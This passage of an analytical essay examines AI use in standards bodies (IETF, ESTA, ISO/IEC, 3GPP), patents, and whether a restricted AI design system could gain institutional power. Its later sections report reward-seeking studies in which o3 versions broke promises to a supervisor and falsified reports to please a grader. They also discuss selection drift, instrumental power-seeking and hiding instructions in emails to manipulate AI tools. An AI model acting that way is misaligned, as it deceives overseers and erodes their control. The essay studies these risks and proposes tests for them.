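Participants also take on duties that software cannot owe. 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #110* reports that the chair of a plenary meeting in December 2025 reminded delegates of their organisations' duty to declare patents. IEEE SA's *Obligations for Participation in IEEE Standards Development* explains that participants are responsible for complying with IEEE's rules on patents and copyright. IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, updated in 2026, tells the experts national bodies send not to let AI replace their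 attendance, participation or decisions.

The IETF has the weakest barrier, since an email to one of its open lists does not prove that a person wrote it. *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that only people may be authors of RFCs, the series in which the IETF publishes its standards. These authors would be responsible for anything an AI tool generated. The proposal covers only the final text, and in June 2026 it was still one participant's draft.

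### The IETF's argument about machine-written text

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained on the IETF's general mailing list about "AI slop", or careless machine-written text, in several working groups. Kathleen Moriarty's reply quotes his description of badly thought-out emails. When others pointed out the mistakes, the senders replied with peculiar politeness, either admitting the misunderstanding or denying it. Hilliard suspected that people were feeding a group's discussions to a language model and asking it to respond. He also thought such models had good uses, including helping people who struggle with English.

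Most of the burden falls on readers. If a model writes a message in one minute and 300 subscribers each spend two minutes on it, the group loses ten hours. John Levine, another participant, thought that many senders saw nothing wrong with what they were doing but that their messages still got in the way of the work.

Several participants wanted authors to disclose their use of AI. Brian Carpenter suggested asking anyone who submitted a draft whether they had used AI and whether they had personally verified its output. Levine expected the worst offenders to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because their employer paid a bonus for each RFC. George Michaelson asked what the IETF would do if it discovered undisclosed AI use just before publication. Rejecting a document at that stage would require a careful definition of the offence and probably an appeals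 process. Carpenter replied that an error which had survived every review was no different from a human error.

"AI-generated" is also difficult to define. Carpenter's email of 16 February includes an objection from Christian Huitema, who asked which documents the term would cover. An author might refine a prompt twenty times, ask a model to improve a finished draft, or let it finish sentences. Huitema wanted the rule to address the actual worry, copyright. Someone who independently writes text similar to another work does not infringe its copyright, but a model may have trained on that work. By then Carpenter had reduced his proposal for drafts to one question, whether the author had used AI at all.

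When Carpenter put a disclosure rule into his authorship guidelines, Martin Thomson objected that it would help authors "duck responsibility". He wrote in June, in an exchange preserved in Eliot's reply, that every AI disclaimer he had seen was an attempt to avoid answering for the text. Carpenter marked the rule as an open issue in his next version, a day later.

### A reader and a writer

One dispute on an IETF list led to a joint document. Chong Feng had used AI to express his ideas in English, and Stephen Farrell had recognised the style and stopped reading. Farrell and Feng (2026), in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, set out both positions. (LLMs are large language models.)

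Farrell mainly complains that people who use these tools rarely ask what someone else meant. The tool picks a likely meaning and responds as if it were certain. Since a reader can't tell how much of a message the sender thought about, Farrell considers it rational to treat such messages as spam. He concedes that this won't work if most people use AI, or if the signs of its use disappear.

Feng describes a more careful practice. An AI assistant finds relevant discussions, and he reads the original messages and decides what he thinks. The assistant then drafts his reply in English. He checks whether the draft says what he meant, often through several rounds, because its drafts tend to hedge where he wanted to take a side. He sends every message himself. The assistant also keeps a record of how he reasons and the positions he has taken, so that its drafts sound more like him.

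Feng's rule is that humans originate ideas and AI carries them out, because he thinks AI cannot originate any. The cryptographic findings of December 2026 showed that this was by then a poor description of AI. The rule still works as a rule about responsibility, since a person who has formed a position can defend it.

They tentatively recommend forming a position before using AI, being open about how one used it, and allowing others to ask. They disagree about whether it would be good or bad if readers could no longer detect AI-assisted messages. They also warn that someone could manipulate other participants' AI tools by hiding instructions in the part of an email that web archives do not display.

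Opinion has moved toward Feng's view. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, describes a shift over about two years from a strong presumption against AI to suggestions that careful use may be a net benefit. Most of this work takes place in English, so a ban would most hurt the many participants who speak it as a second language.

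Another argument for allowing AI is that it can find errors. In February Carpenter suggested asking a model to check a protocol for race conditions, which are faults that occur only when events happen in an unexpected order. He thought the tools were not quite ready, but that caution was soon out of date. A report of such a fault can be quick to check because it can list the exact sequence of events that makes the protocol fail, while a long argument for one design over another takes much longer to assess. Standards bodies might therefore do better to ask for evidence that others can check than to ask how someone produced the text.

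### Bans, permissions and silence

ESTA, a trade association that writes standards for entertainment technology such as stage lighting, bans participants from using AI to develop content for a draft, form an opinion on one or support a vote. Its *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2026), approved on 28 January, also forbids them to submit a draft to an AI tool "for any purpose whatsoever", which would rule out translation. ESTA argues that consensus depends on human understanding, judgement and even bias, and that relying on AI undermines them.

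ESTA relies mainly on trust. If it suspects AI use, it asks for an explanation and runs detection software on the text. It irrevocably dismisses a comment or vote that contains "AI fingerprints", though the participant can appeal. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, the people whom AI helps most. Newer detectors may be better.

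The policy also covers ideas, which carry no evidence of their source. If a restricted design system produced a new way to control stage lights and an engineer described it in her own words, ESTA would have no machine-written text to test. A ban of this kind can keep machine-written prose out of a committee, but it relies on participants' honesty to exclude machine-made designs.

The Compressed Gas Association (CGA) has a narrower rule. Contributors may not submit material that generative AI has substantively written, and they must disclose any AI assistance.

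IEC and ISO let experts use any AI tool for brainstorming and research, but experts may edit a draft standard only with a tool provided by the organisations' secretariats or, in some cases, by a national member. One reason is confidentiality, since a public tool might store an unpublished draft or train on it. An operator could presumably bring in a design that its own AI system produced as research, if a person checked it and wrote it up.

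*Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Advisory Board, lets individuals decide whether to use these models and holds them responsible for the result. The board sees benefits in using them for quick demonstrations, tests and searches for gaps in a standard. Its concerns include subtle errors and "second-hand burdening", where one person generates text that others then have to read.

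Other bodies apply their existing rules to AI-generated contributions. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Policy on Notification Concerning AI Generated Content* (2023) requires chairs to remind participants that such contributions fall under the Forum's intellectual property policy. When ETSI revised its directives in September 2026, none of the changes it listed concerned AI-generated contributions. At ETSI, 3GPP and IEEE, the member or participant who submits a document has the same patent duties whether a person or a machine designed its contents.

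### Designs that nobody can patent

Once published, an AI-made design with no human inventor can still count against other people's later patents, because an invention has to be new. An earlier publication generally counts regardless of who wrote it, as long as the public could find it and a skilled engineer could follow it. In 2024 the US Patent Office invited comments on whether AI-generated publications should be treated the same way.

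Suppose an AI system lists three ways for an electricity meter to set its threshold: receive it from the base station, store it permanently, or calculate it from the past week's signal. If the operator publishes the list with enough detail, nobody who applies later can validly patent any of the three. A competitor could still patent a real improvement, and any application it had filed before the publication would be unaffected. To block or overturn a later patent on one of the three, a patent examiner would have to find the list, or an implementer would have to produce it in court.

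Publishing a design produced by an AI system gives the operator no royalty, but it can prevent someone else from collecting one. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to publish its system's designs, while a firm that depends on licence income would want to find a human inventor for them.

AI may also make it harder to patent human inventions. An invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to a skilled engineer, and more inventions may look obvious if such engineers routinely use AI. Courts have not yet settled how much AI use changes this test.

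A committee can also put an unpatented design into a standard, which manufacturers then have to follow without paying for it.

### The operator's position

Under these rules, a restricted design system cannot hold patents, votes or offices, but its operator can. A company could apply for patents on the system's designs if its engineers developed them far enough to count as the inventors, and it could join ETSI and send delegates to 3GPP. 3GPP caps a corporate group's votes, but patent law does not similarly limit how many patents a company may own, so a productive system could increase the operator's patent holdings much faster than its votes.

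The rules are also better at controlling who signs a document than who makes the decisions in it. A delegate could ask a general-purpose AI system which compromise to accept and then propose it as her own. IEC and ISO forbid this, but the other delegates would probably not notice. *AI in standards participation*, a set of slides for the IETF's July 2026 meeting, already presents notes that would help an AI system give such advice. The notes explain how the IETF works, including that nothing is decided until a chair declares it.

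## What counts as a model of institutions

An AI system that reads notes on how the IETF works has information about an institution. A restricted design system is harder to classify. Even if its developers withheld such notes, its designs can suit a committee, because knowledge of institutions can be present in four places: a representation of the committee inside the system, habits learned from technical documents, the wording of the task, and people's choice of which designs to keep.

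### Representations and habits

The clearest case is a system with a component that forecasts how a committee will respond. For the electricity meter standard, the component might estimate that 60 percent of members would vote for a threshold sent by the base station and 80 percent for a stored one. Since 3GPP requires 71 percent, the system would propose the stored threshold even if the transmitted one worked slightly better. The inspections in the STEM AI proposal are meant to find this kind of component.

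A system can also learn patterns from standards texts, patents and meeting records without anyone intending it. 3GPP's archive shows which change requests a group approved and which it only noted. A system trained on the archive might learn that successful requests usually keep the existing message format. This pattern partly reflects sound engineering, because old equipment has to keep working, and partly reflects what members were willing to accept. The system can reproduce the pattern without distinguishing between these reasons.

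In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call such traces implicit human models. They think an AI system trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. For radio design, this would mean training on simulated channels instead of 3GPP's documents. The system would then have less information about committees, but also less about the equipment its designs must work with.

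### Requirements that reflect past bargains

Suppose the operator asks for a way to deliver meter readings when reception is poor, and requires the base station to send the threshold. The requirement may come from an engineering need, from an old compromise between network operators and meter makers, or from a lawyer who wants the design to fall within a patent claim. The system receives the same request in all three cases and would produce the same design.

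Most real specifications contain requirements like this. A bandwidth limit for a 6G phone, for example, would reflect the dispute that 3GPP settled in Fukuoka. Kumar and Garrabrant say that either people or a system without human models must turn a useful task into a well-specified one that does not depend on human preferences. In standards work, the person who writes the specification can supply the institutional knowledge that the system lacks.

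The system can learn the result of a bargain from a requirement, but not how the bargain came about. If it knew only the bandwidth limit, it could not predict whether device makers would accept a higher one next year.

### How selection can favour the operator

The last place a model of institutions could be is outside the system, in people who understand the committee and select among the system's designs, even though the system itself does not understand the committee. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work.

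An operator's system produces 100 designs for the meter standard, all equally good as engineering. They differ only in how strongly they favour the operator's patents. The operator scores each design by how readily the committee would adopt it. The scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how strongly the designs favour the patents, perhaps because the operator's delegates argue harder for designs that would earn royalties.

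The operator keeps the 10 designs with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 10 percent average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their average on the trait is therefore higher than that of all 100 designs by

0.3 × 1.755 = about 0.53 standard deviations

The operator then retrains the system on these 10 designs. If retraining passes on half of the difference, the next batch averages about 0.26 standard deviations higher than the last. After five rounds, the average has moved by

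5 × 0.5 × 0.53 = about 1.3 standard deviations

About half of the new designs would now favour the operator's patents strongly enough to have ranked in the top tenth at the start. Engineering tests would not reveal the change, because the designs are still equally good. The system has no representation of a committee, and nobody has asked it to favour any patents.

The result depends heavily on the correlation and on how selective the operator is:

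| Correlation between adoption and the trait | Shift after five rounds, keeping the top 10% | Shift after five rounds, keeping the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. The link between attending meetings and owning essential patents suggests that adoption depends on more than engineering, but it is not enough to estimate the correlation. The correlation could also change. If other companies noticed that the designs were getting more expensive to license, they might resist them, and the drift could stop or reverse.

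The calculation also assumes that every batch varies as much as the first. Choosing the top 10 percent would by itself narrow the spread of the trait by only about 4 percent, but retraining on just 10 designs could narrow it much more and slow the drift.

### The same calculation in AI training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this calculation for AI models. It has the form of the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average across generations:

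ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is the trait score of one output, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance measures whether training favours outputs that have the trait. The second term covers changes in the scores. In the meter example, ω is 10 for each design the operator keeps and 0 for the rest, which gives a covariance of 0.53. The half that retraining loses is in the second term.

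They tested the equation on a small language model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and the prompt included an answer that someone else had supposedly suggested. The grader rewarded only correct answers. If the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. If they were right 25 percent of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, they had almost no effect by the end of training. The covariances predicted the final change to within about three percentage points.

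This is good evidence that training can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards directly. However, the equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model and does not forecast a whole training run. Soubki and colleagues point out that a trait cannot spread if no output has it. If none of the 100 meter designs used the operator's patents, selection could not make their use more common.

Biologists also describe natural selection as a learning process in which a population accumulates information about its environment (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026, *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*). An individual bacterium does not have to represent the antibiotic that killed its competitors. Similarly, the 10 designs that the operator keeps carry information about the committee, and retraining transfers some of it to the system.

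### Searching inside the system

Kumar and Garrabrant call this kind of pressure outer-loop optimisation. They worry more about in-loop optimisation, where the system itself uses a model of people to search for designs those people will approve.

In the meter example, suppose the system could predict the committee's scores accurately and used its predictions to search a million designs. The best-scoring design would on average be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected value on the trait would be 0.3 × 4.9, or about 1.5. A single internal search would favour the operator's patents more than five rounds of outside selection would.

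Outside selection is also slow if the operator waits for real committees, since each round could take months or years. But the operator could have its own patent lawyers choose the best designs every Friday and finish five rounds in five weeks. Outside selection applies weaker pressure per round, but the operator can make up much of the difference by repeating rounds quickly.

### What excluding people costs

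The main argument against excluding human models is that doing so also limits oversight. People can examine how a system reasons, as well as what it produces, and train it to reason better. A system trained on this feedback is likely to learn something about the people who give it. If developers withhold the feedback to prevent this, they may fail to correct dangerous reasoning. They therefore have to weigh the risk of manipulation against the risk of poor supervision. Steering AI towards physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing would reduce the risk of manipulation, but would not by itself provide supervision.

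Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing safety methods might still work if feedback came from an independent algorithm instead of people. A radio simulator could provide some of this feedback, because it can measure errors and power consumption. It could not assess whether a specification is clear, or detect a security risk that nobody had included in the simulation.

Developers could also let people review designs without training the system on their verdicts. This keeps most information about the reviewers out of the system. But if the developers abandon systems that do badly in review and build new ones, they still select for systems that reviewers like.

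### When a habit becomes a model

After five rounds of selection, the meter system proposes thresholds sent by base stations more often than before. If the operator started submitting its designs to a committee that disliked such thresholds, the system would keep proposing them. Its tendency suited the old committee but doesn't let it predict what a new one will do, so it still has no model of institutions.

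A system could also learn separate habits for separate committees. It might store the threshold in the meter when a document has an IEEE heading and in the base station when it has a 3GPP heading. This is a small model of those two bodies, even if the system has no concept of a vote or a company. The model would not help with a committee the system had never encountered. A fuller model would let the system predict a new committee's response from facts about it, such as who its members are and what they sell.

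*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions, where influence means how different the actions would have been without it. By this standard, the test is whether information about the committee changes the design while the engineering problem stays the same.

### What language models learn about their graders

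*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applies a similar standard to language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, just as the meter system can produce popular designs without representing a committee.

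To measure it, they trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task they could complete only by using it.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A task that gave the models an incentive to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

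They also tested coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

The size of the effect varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. It also varies between models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to pursue what its grader rewards, but it does not always do so.

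Researchers are now trying to explain when it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A simpler model, in the blog post *Physics of RL*, compares reasoning about reward with skills specific to one training environment. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins only if it works better from the start or improves faster. With many environments, it has an additional advantage, as long as it transfers between them at least as well as the specific skills do. The post warns against taking the model's details too seriously.

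### How far this applies to a design system

The selection calculation should apply to a restricted design system with little change. It requires only that the system produces varied designs, whatever their subject, and that later training favours some of them.

The results on reward-seeking are less likely to carry over. Language models like o3 are trained on a great deal of text about companies, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can build on that information. A system trained only on simulated radio channels would have to infer from its feedback that someone was judging it. The experimental method would not carry over directly either, because it changes a model's beliefs by giving it documents to read.

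Whether a reward-seeking system develops a model of institutions depends largely on what grades it. If a simulator scores its designs, the system might look for faults in the simulator, which would make the designs worse but would not require any information about people. If a committee scores them, a model of the grader is a model of an institution. An operator who rewarded a system for getting designs adopted would therefore push it towards modelling institutions, even if all its tasks were purely technical.

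Working with several standards bodies could add to this pressure. A system that designs error-correcting codes for one 3GPP group is close to the single-environment case in *Physics of RL*, where training can easily favor specific skills. If the operator used the same system for 3GPP, IEEE and ISO and rewarded adoption at all three, a general strategy of working out what the judges want would be useful more often.

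### Tests that could tell the four apart

An operator could give the system the same engineering problem several times and change only the committee. It could replace 3GPP's name and document format with IEEE's, for example, while keeping every technical requirement. The expected results depend on where the institutional knowledge is:

| Where the knowledge is | What happens when only the committee changes | What should remove the effect |
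|---|---|---|
| A representation of committees | Designs change at once, even for an unfamiliar committee if the system gets enough facts about it | Disabling the representation |
| Habits from documents | Designs change only if the committee resembles one in the documents | Retraining without those documents |
| The task specification | Designs stay the same until someone rewrites the requirements | Stating the engineering goal without the inherited requirements |
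| Outside selection | Designs stay the same at first, then drift over several rounds | Choosing at random among equally good designs |

Showing the system only one committee's preferences would give an ambiguous result. If the records show the committee approving thresholds sent by base stations, the system may treat the approval as evidence that those thresholds work better. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments, where models given one authority's preference generalized it to other authorities, so their documents give two authorities opposite preferences and then swap them.

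An operator could use this design with two invented committees. In the records for one copy of the system, committee A approves thresholds sent by base stations and committee B approves stored ones. The records for the other copy reverse this. Both copies then get the same meter problem, addressed to committee A. If their designs consistently differ in the direction of A's recorded preference, the system is using information about committees, because the engineering problem is identical. The operator should delete both copies afterwards, since they contain information a restricted design system is supposed to lack.

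To test for outside selection, the operator could retrain one copy on the 10 designs that the committee likes best and another on 10 random designs of equal quality. If only the first copy's designs increasingly favour the operator's patents over several rounds, selection is the likely cause. Scoring the designs for this would take both a patent lawyer and an engineer. Selection may also be changing other traits that nobody has thought to score.

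## Whether design work alone could lead to institutional power

Suppose an operator runs these tests and finds that its system has no information about committees. The system's designs might still lead to institutional power. An argument that they could has five premises:

1. A restricted design system can repeatedly produce designs good enough to adopt.
2. Technical merit is enough to get a design adopted.
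3. Adopted designs create rights or dependence.
4. The resulting power belongs to the system or serves its ends.
5. None of this needs a model of institutions.

If all five were true, leaving people out of a system's training would do little to limit its influence over them. If only the fourth were false, the designs would still give power to someone, most likely the operator.

### Are the designs good enough?

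In 2026 AI systems solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Four days later OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson 2026), a computer scientist's blog post from that week, also lists proofs by both companies that VP and VNP, two important classes of algebraic problems, are different. AI systems are therefore producing such results repeatedly, as the argument requires.

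Another result on his list is closer to standards work. Phones and Wi-Fi devices use the Fourier transform to separate a radio signal into its frequencies. For N points, the usual method takes a number of steps proportional to N × log N. OpenAI proved that the minimum grows roughly as N × √(log N). For 4,096 points, a size that 5G equipment uses, the logarithm is 12 and its square root is about 3.5, which suggests a saving of about 70 percent. But these formulas leave out constant factors, which could cancel the saving at this size. Someone would still have to design a circuit that beats the existing ones, much as engineers spent years adapting Arıkan's polar codes to short messages.

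These results came from general-purpose models trained on large amounts of human writing, so they do not show that a restricted design system could do as well. But the problems have little to do with people, and a proof checker or a radio simulator can score attempts without human judgement. A restricted system could plausibly produce excellent designs for problems that software can score.

### Why a proof differs from a standard

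Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. Volunteers had confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker needed less than half an hour for the whole proof.

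A standards committee has no agreed statement to check a design against. Its members have different costs, and they write the requirements themselves. Suppose engineers have found two ways for an electricity meter to send its readings, A and B, and a restricted design system then finds C:

| Design | Cost per meter | Radio time per reading | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cents | 3 milliseconds | 10 years |
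| B | 30 cents | 2 milliseconds | 12 years |
| C | 20 cents | 2 milliseconds | 12 years |

Meter makers prefer A because it is cheaper. Network operators want to save radio time, and electricity companies want longer battery life, so both prefer B. No proof can settle the choice between A and B, because the choice depends on whose interests matter more.

C is at least as good as both on every measure, so everyone has a reason to accept it. Good engineering can therefore end some disputes that look political, but not all of them, because eventually no design can improve one measure without worsening another. A company that has already made chips for A may also oppose C to protect that investment, which the table doesn't include.

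### When merit is enough

A restricted design system cannot submit C to 3GPP or find the four members needed to support a work item. But C's merit can give others a reason to do both. A network operator that would save $10 million a year with C has a good reason to propose it, whoever designed it. In the Wi-Fi case, other companies took the radio design through IEEE without CSIRO's help.

So technical merit can be enough in a weaker sense, if the advantage is large and someone with access to the committee stands to gain from it. It will seldom be enough for a standard's many small choices, because nobody gains enough from a slightly better option to argue for it.

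A large supply of good designs could also make merit count for less. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, drew about 800 submissions in each of the past two years, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665. A standards group with 40 hours of meeting time could spend three minutes on each of 800 documents, but less than 90 seconds on each of 1,665. The group would probably rely more on shortcuts, such as the proposer's reputation or the number of companies already in favour.

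AI could also help review proposals, and STOC already lets its reviewers use language models. If software can measure what the committee cares about, the committee could test every proposal and discuss only the best. If it can't, having more good proposals would probably make allies more valuable.

### Dependence without a patent

A contributor whose design is adopted into a standard has no right to payment without a patent. But a committee can come to depend on whoever can explain or maintain a design, even if that person holds no patent or committee office.

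Suppose the meter committee adopts an error-correcting code that relies on a table of 1,024 numbers. A restricted design system produced the table, and in simulations the code loses fewer readings than any alternative. Engineers can implement the code easily, but none can explain why these particular numbers work. The meters can receive a new table by radio, but the circuit that uses it is built into their chips.

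Three years later, electricity companies want to send longer messages, which need 2,048 numbers. The committee's engineers try to extend the table, but the code performs badly. They can either ask the system's operator for a new table or switch to a code they understand and replace the chips in 10 million meters. If each replacement costs $20, the operator could ask for almost $200 million for what may be an afternoon's computing.

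This resembles hold-up, but a FRAND promise would not help, because it covers essential patents and the operator has none. Committees already depend on a few human experts, but they can question those experts, and companies can hire them or train replacements.

The STOC committee is already worried about people presenting work they do not understand. It writes that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. People who submit such a paper would probably be unable to explain the result well or identify the natural next steps. This leads to a bad talk at a conference, but in a standards committee the next step may be a correction that millions of devices need.

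Recent mathematics suggests that such gaps in understanding can be large. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, KIberblick reported that nobody had yet understood it. Aaronson expects most of the new proofs to be correct but thinks understanding them might take years.

OpenAI's matrix paper is 111 pages long, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), and it contained a result that the company had not pointed out. While proving its main theorem, the model had also proved that circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list itself. Researchers had been trying to prove a result of this kind since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two computer scientists outside OpenAI, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it after publication.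 Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". An operator could similarly overlook an important property of a design, and that property might be a weakness.

People can sometimes catch up quickly. OpenAI released its faster method for multiplying matrices on 6 October, and by 27 October a human expert had published Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A competitor's AI system might also explain or extend the meter table, and then the operator could no longer charge whatever it wanted. But matrix multiplication is a famous problem, and few experts would spend three weeks on a table in a standard for electricity meters. Dependence therefore seems most likely in obscure parts of a standard that need frequent changes.

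The operator holds the power in this example because it controls access to the system. If the operator let anyone run the system, nobody could charge much for a new table, but the committee would still have to accept tables it could not explain.

### Four thought experiments

How the operator uses and trains the design system partly determines whether the power could ever belong to the system itself. In each of the following cases, the same restricted system produces 100 designs for the meter standard, the committee adopts one, and manufacturers sell 50 million meters a year.

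#### The operator publishes the designs

The operator puts all 100 designs online and takes no further part. A telecom carrier likes one and proposes it to the committee, which adopts it. The design is now part of a standard that the committee controls. Nobody collects a royalty on the design unless a competitor had already filed a patent application that covers it.

The system has learned nothing about institutions, though its habits may still have wide effects. For example, if it tends to assume that meters have plenty of memory, manufacturers may all have to buy more memory. But the system cannot use this influence to obtain anything else.

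#### A firm patents and promotes them

Now a firm runs the system. Its engineers develop the designs far enough to count as inventors, its lawyers apply for patents, and its delegates promote the designs in the committee. The firm earns 10 cents per meter from the adopted design, or $5 million a year.

The system and its 100 designs are the same as before, so the additional power must come from what the firm did, with people supplying all the institutional knowledge. The firm also holds that power, since it owns the patents and can decide whether to sue.

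#### The operator retrains the system on adopted designs

The operator now trains the next version of the system on adopted designs. The system learns to produce designs that suit this committee, and the earlier calculation shows how these could come to favour the firm's patents. The firm earns more royalties, but the system still holds no right or office.

But selection could also favour designs that keep the system in use. Suppose 10 percent of its designs, like the meter table, are hard to extend without its help. Customers with these designs come back, and the operator counts each return as another success. If these designs therefore count twice in retraining, and each new batch has the same mix of designs as the training examples, their share rises from 10 to 18 percent after one round and to 64 percent after four.

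The system would get more work, and probably more computing power, even though nobody planned this and the system has no representation of a customer. This is the closest design work comes to serving a system that has no model of institutions. Calling the result one of the system's ends would be misleading, because the system would not adjust its designs if customers stopped coming back. The operator could stop the process by changing how it counts success, but would first have to notice the trend.

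#### The operator rewards licence income

Finally, the operator trains the system to maximise the firm's licence income. Consider two of its designs:

| | Design D | Design E |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per meter | 10 cents | 6 cents |
| Chance that the committee adopts it | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that the patent is essential if adopted | 20% | 80% |
| Royalty per meter if the patent is essential | 5 cents | 3 cents |
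| Expected royalty per meter | 0.5 cents | 0.96 cents |

D is the better design, but the firm could expect to earn $480,000 a year from E and $250,000 from D. A system would choose D if rewarded for savings and E if rewarded for licence income. To find designs like E reliably, the system would need information about what committees accept, what patents cover and what manufacturers will pay, and a radio simulator can't supply any of it.

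Actual licence income arrives too slowly to train the system on, since court cases over royalties can last a decade. The operator would probably use its lawyers' forecasts instead, and the system would learn what the lawyers expect. It might acquire only a few habits from this training, but if it learned to predict how a new committee or court would respond, it would no longer be a restricted design system.

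The firm still owns the patents, but the system now selects designs for the power they bring. In these examples, the system works towards institutional power only after training has given it a reason to model institutions. Whether the system models institutions affects its own power much more than the firm's.

### Could the system have ends of its own?

The fourth premise could also be true if a system had goals that its operator did not intend. Hubinger warns that even an ideal STEM AI would probably be unsafe because of instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power, which would help with nearly every engineering problem.

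If the operator scores each design in a simulator and trains the system only on that score, nothing that happens in a committee affects training. The system gets the same score whether the committee adopts or rejects the design, so training does not reward the system for gaining influence.

However, a training score does not fully determine what a capable system will do, so the system could acquire goals that nobody rewarded. The risk is probably higher if the reward depends on events in the world over a long period, as licence income does. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the system from running its own search for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that any such search considers only the immediate task. He expects both to be easier if the system does not model humans, because a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

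A system with a harmful goal would also need a way to pursue it. Without information about companies, it could not work out that a patent can earn money, which can buy computers. It could learn this by trial and error, but each trial in a real committee would take months or years. A technical route, such as exploiting a flaw in the computer it runs on, would suit its knowledge much better. Hubinger's warning is therefore a good reason to keep such a system under close control, but weaker evidence that the system would gain power through standards.

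### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose influence without any AI system gaining power for itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

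If AI replaces that work, people are no longer needed for it, and their deliberate influence weakens too. Companies that insist on careful human oversight may lose business to those that do not. A company that profits from replacing people can also spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion. None of this requires a deliberate power grab, and every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its users asked.

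Kulveit and colleagues write about society as a whole, but their argument also applies to a standards committee. Companies train experts in error correction partly because they need people who can judge a competitor's proposal. If AI systems write and review the proposals, companies have less reason to train these experts. The votes and the 71 percent threshold would remain, but delegates who could not judge a proposal would mostly pass on what their AI systems recommended. Kulveit and colleagues warn of the same problem in government, where reviewing an AI system's decisions may require more AI.

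*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Tests on one design system would therefore be unlikely to reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A standards body could check how much of its adopted text can be explained by someone other than the proposer.

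Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this and a similar scenario for treating technology as the main cause of social change. He objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that both show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and change direction, partly in response to what they believe is coming.

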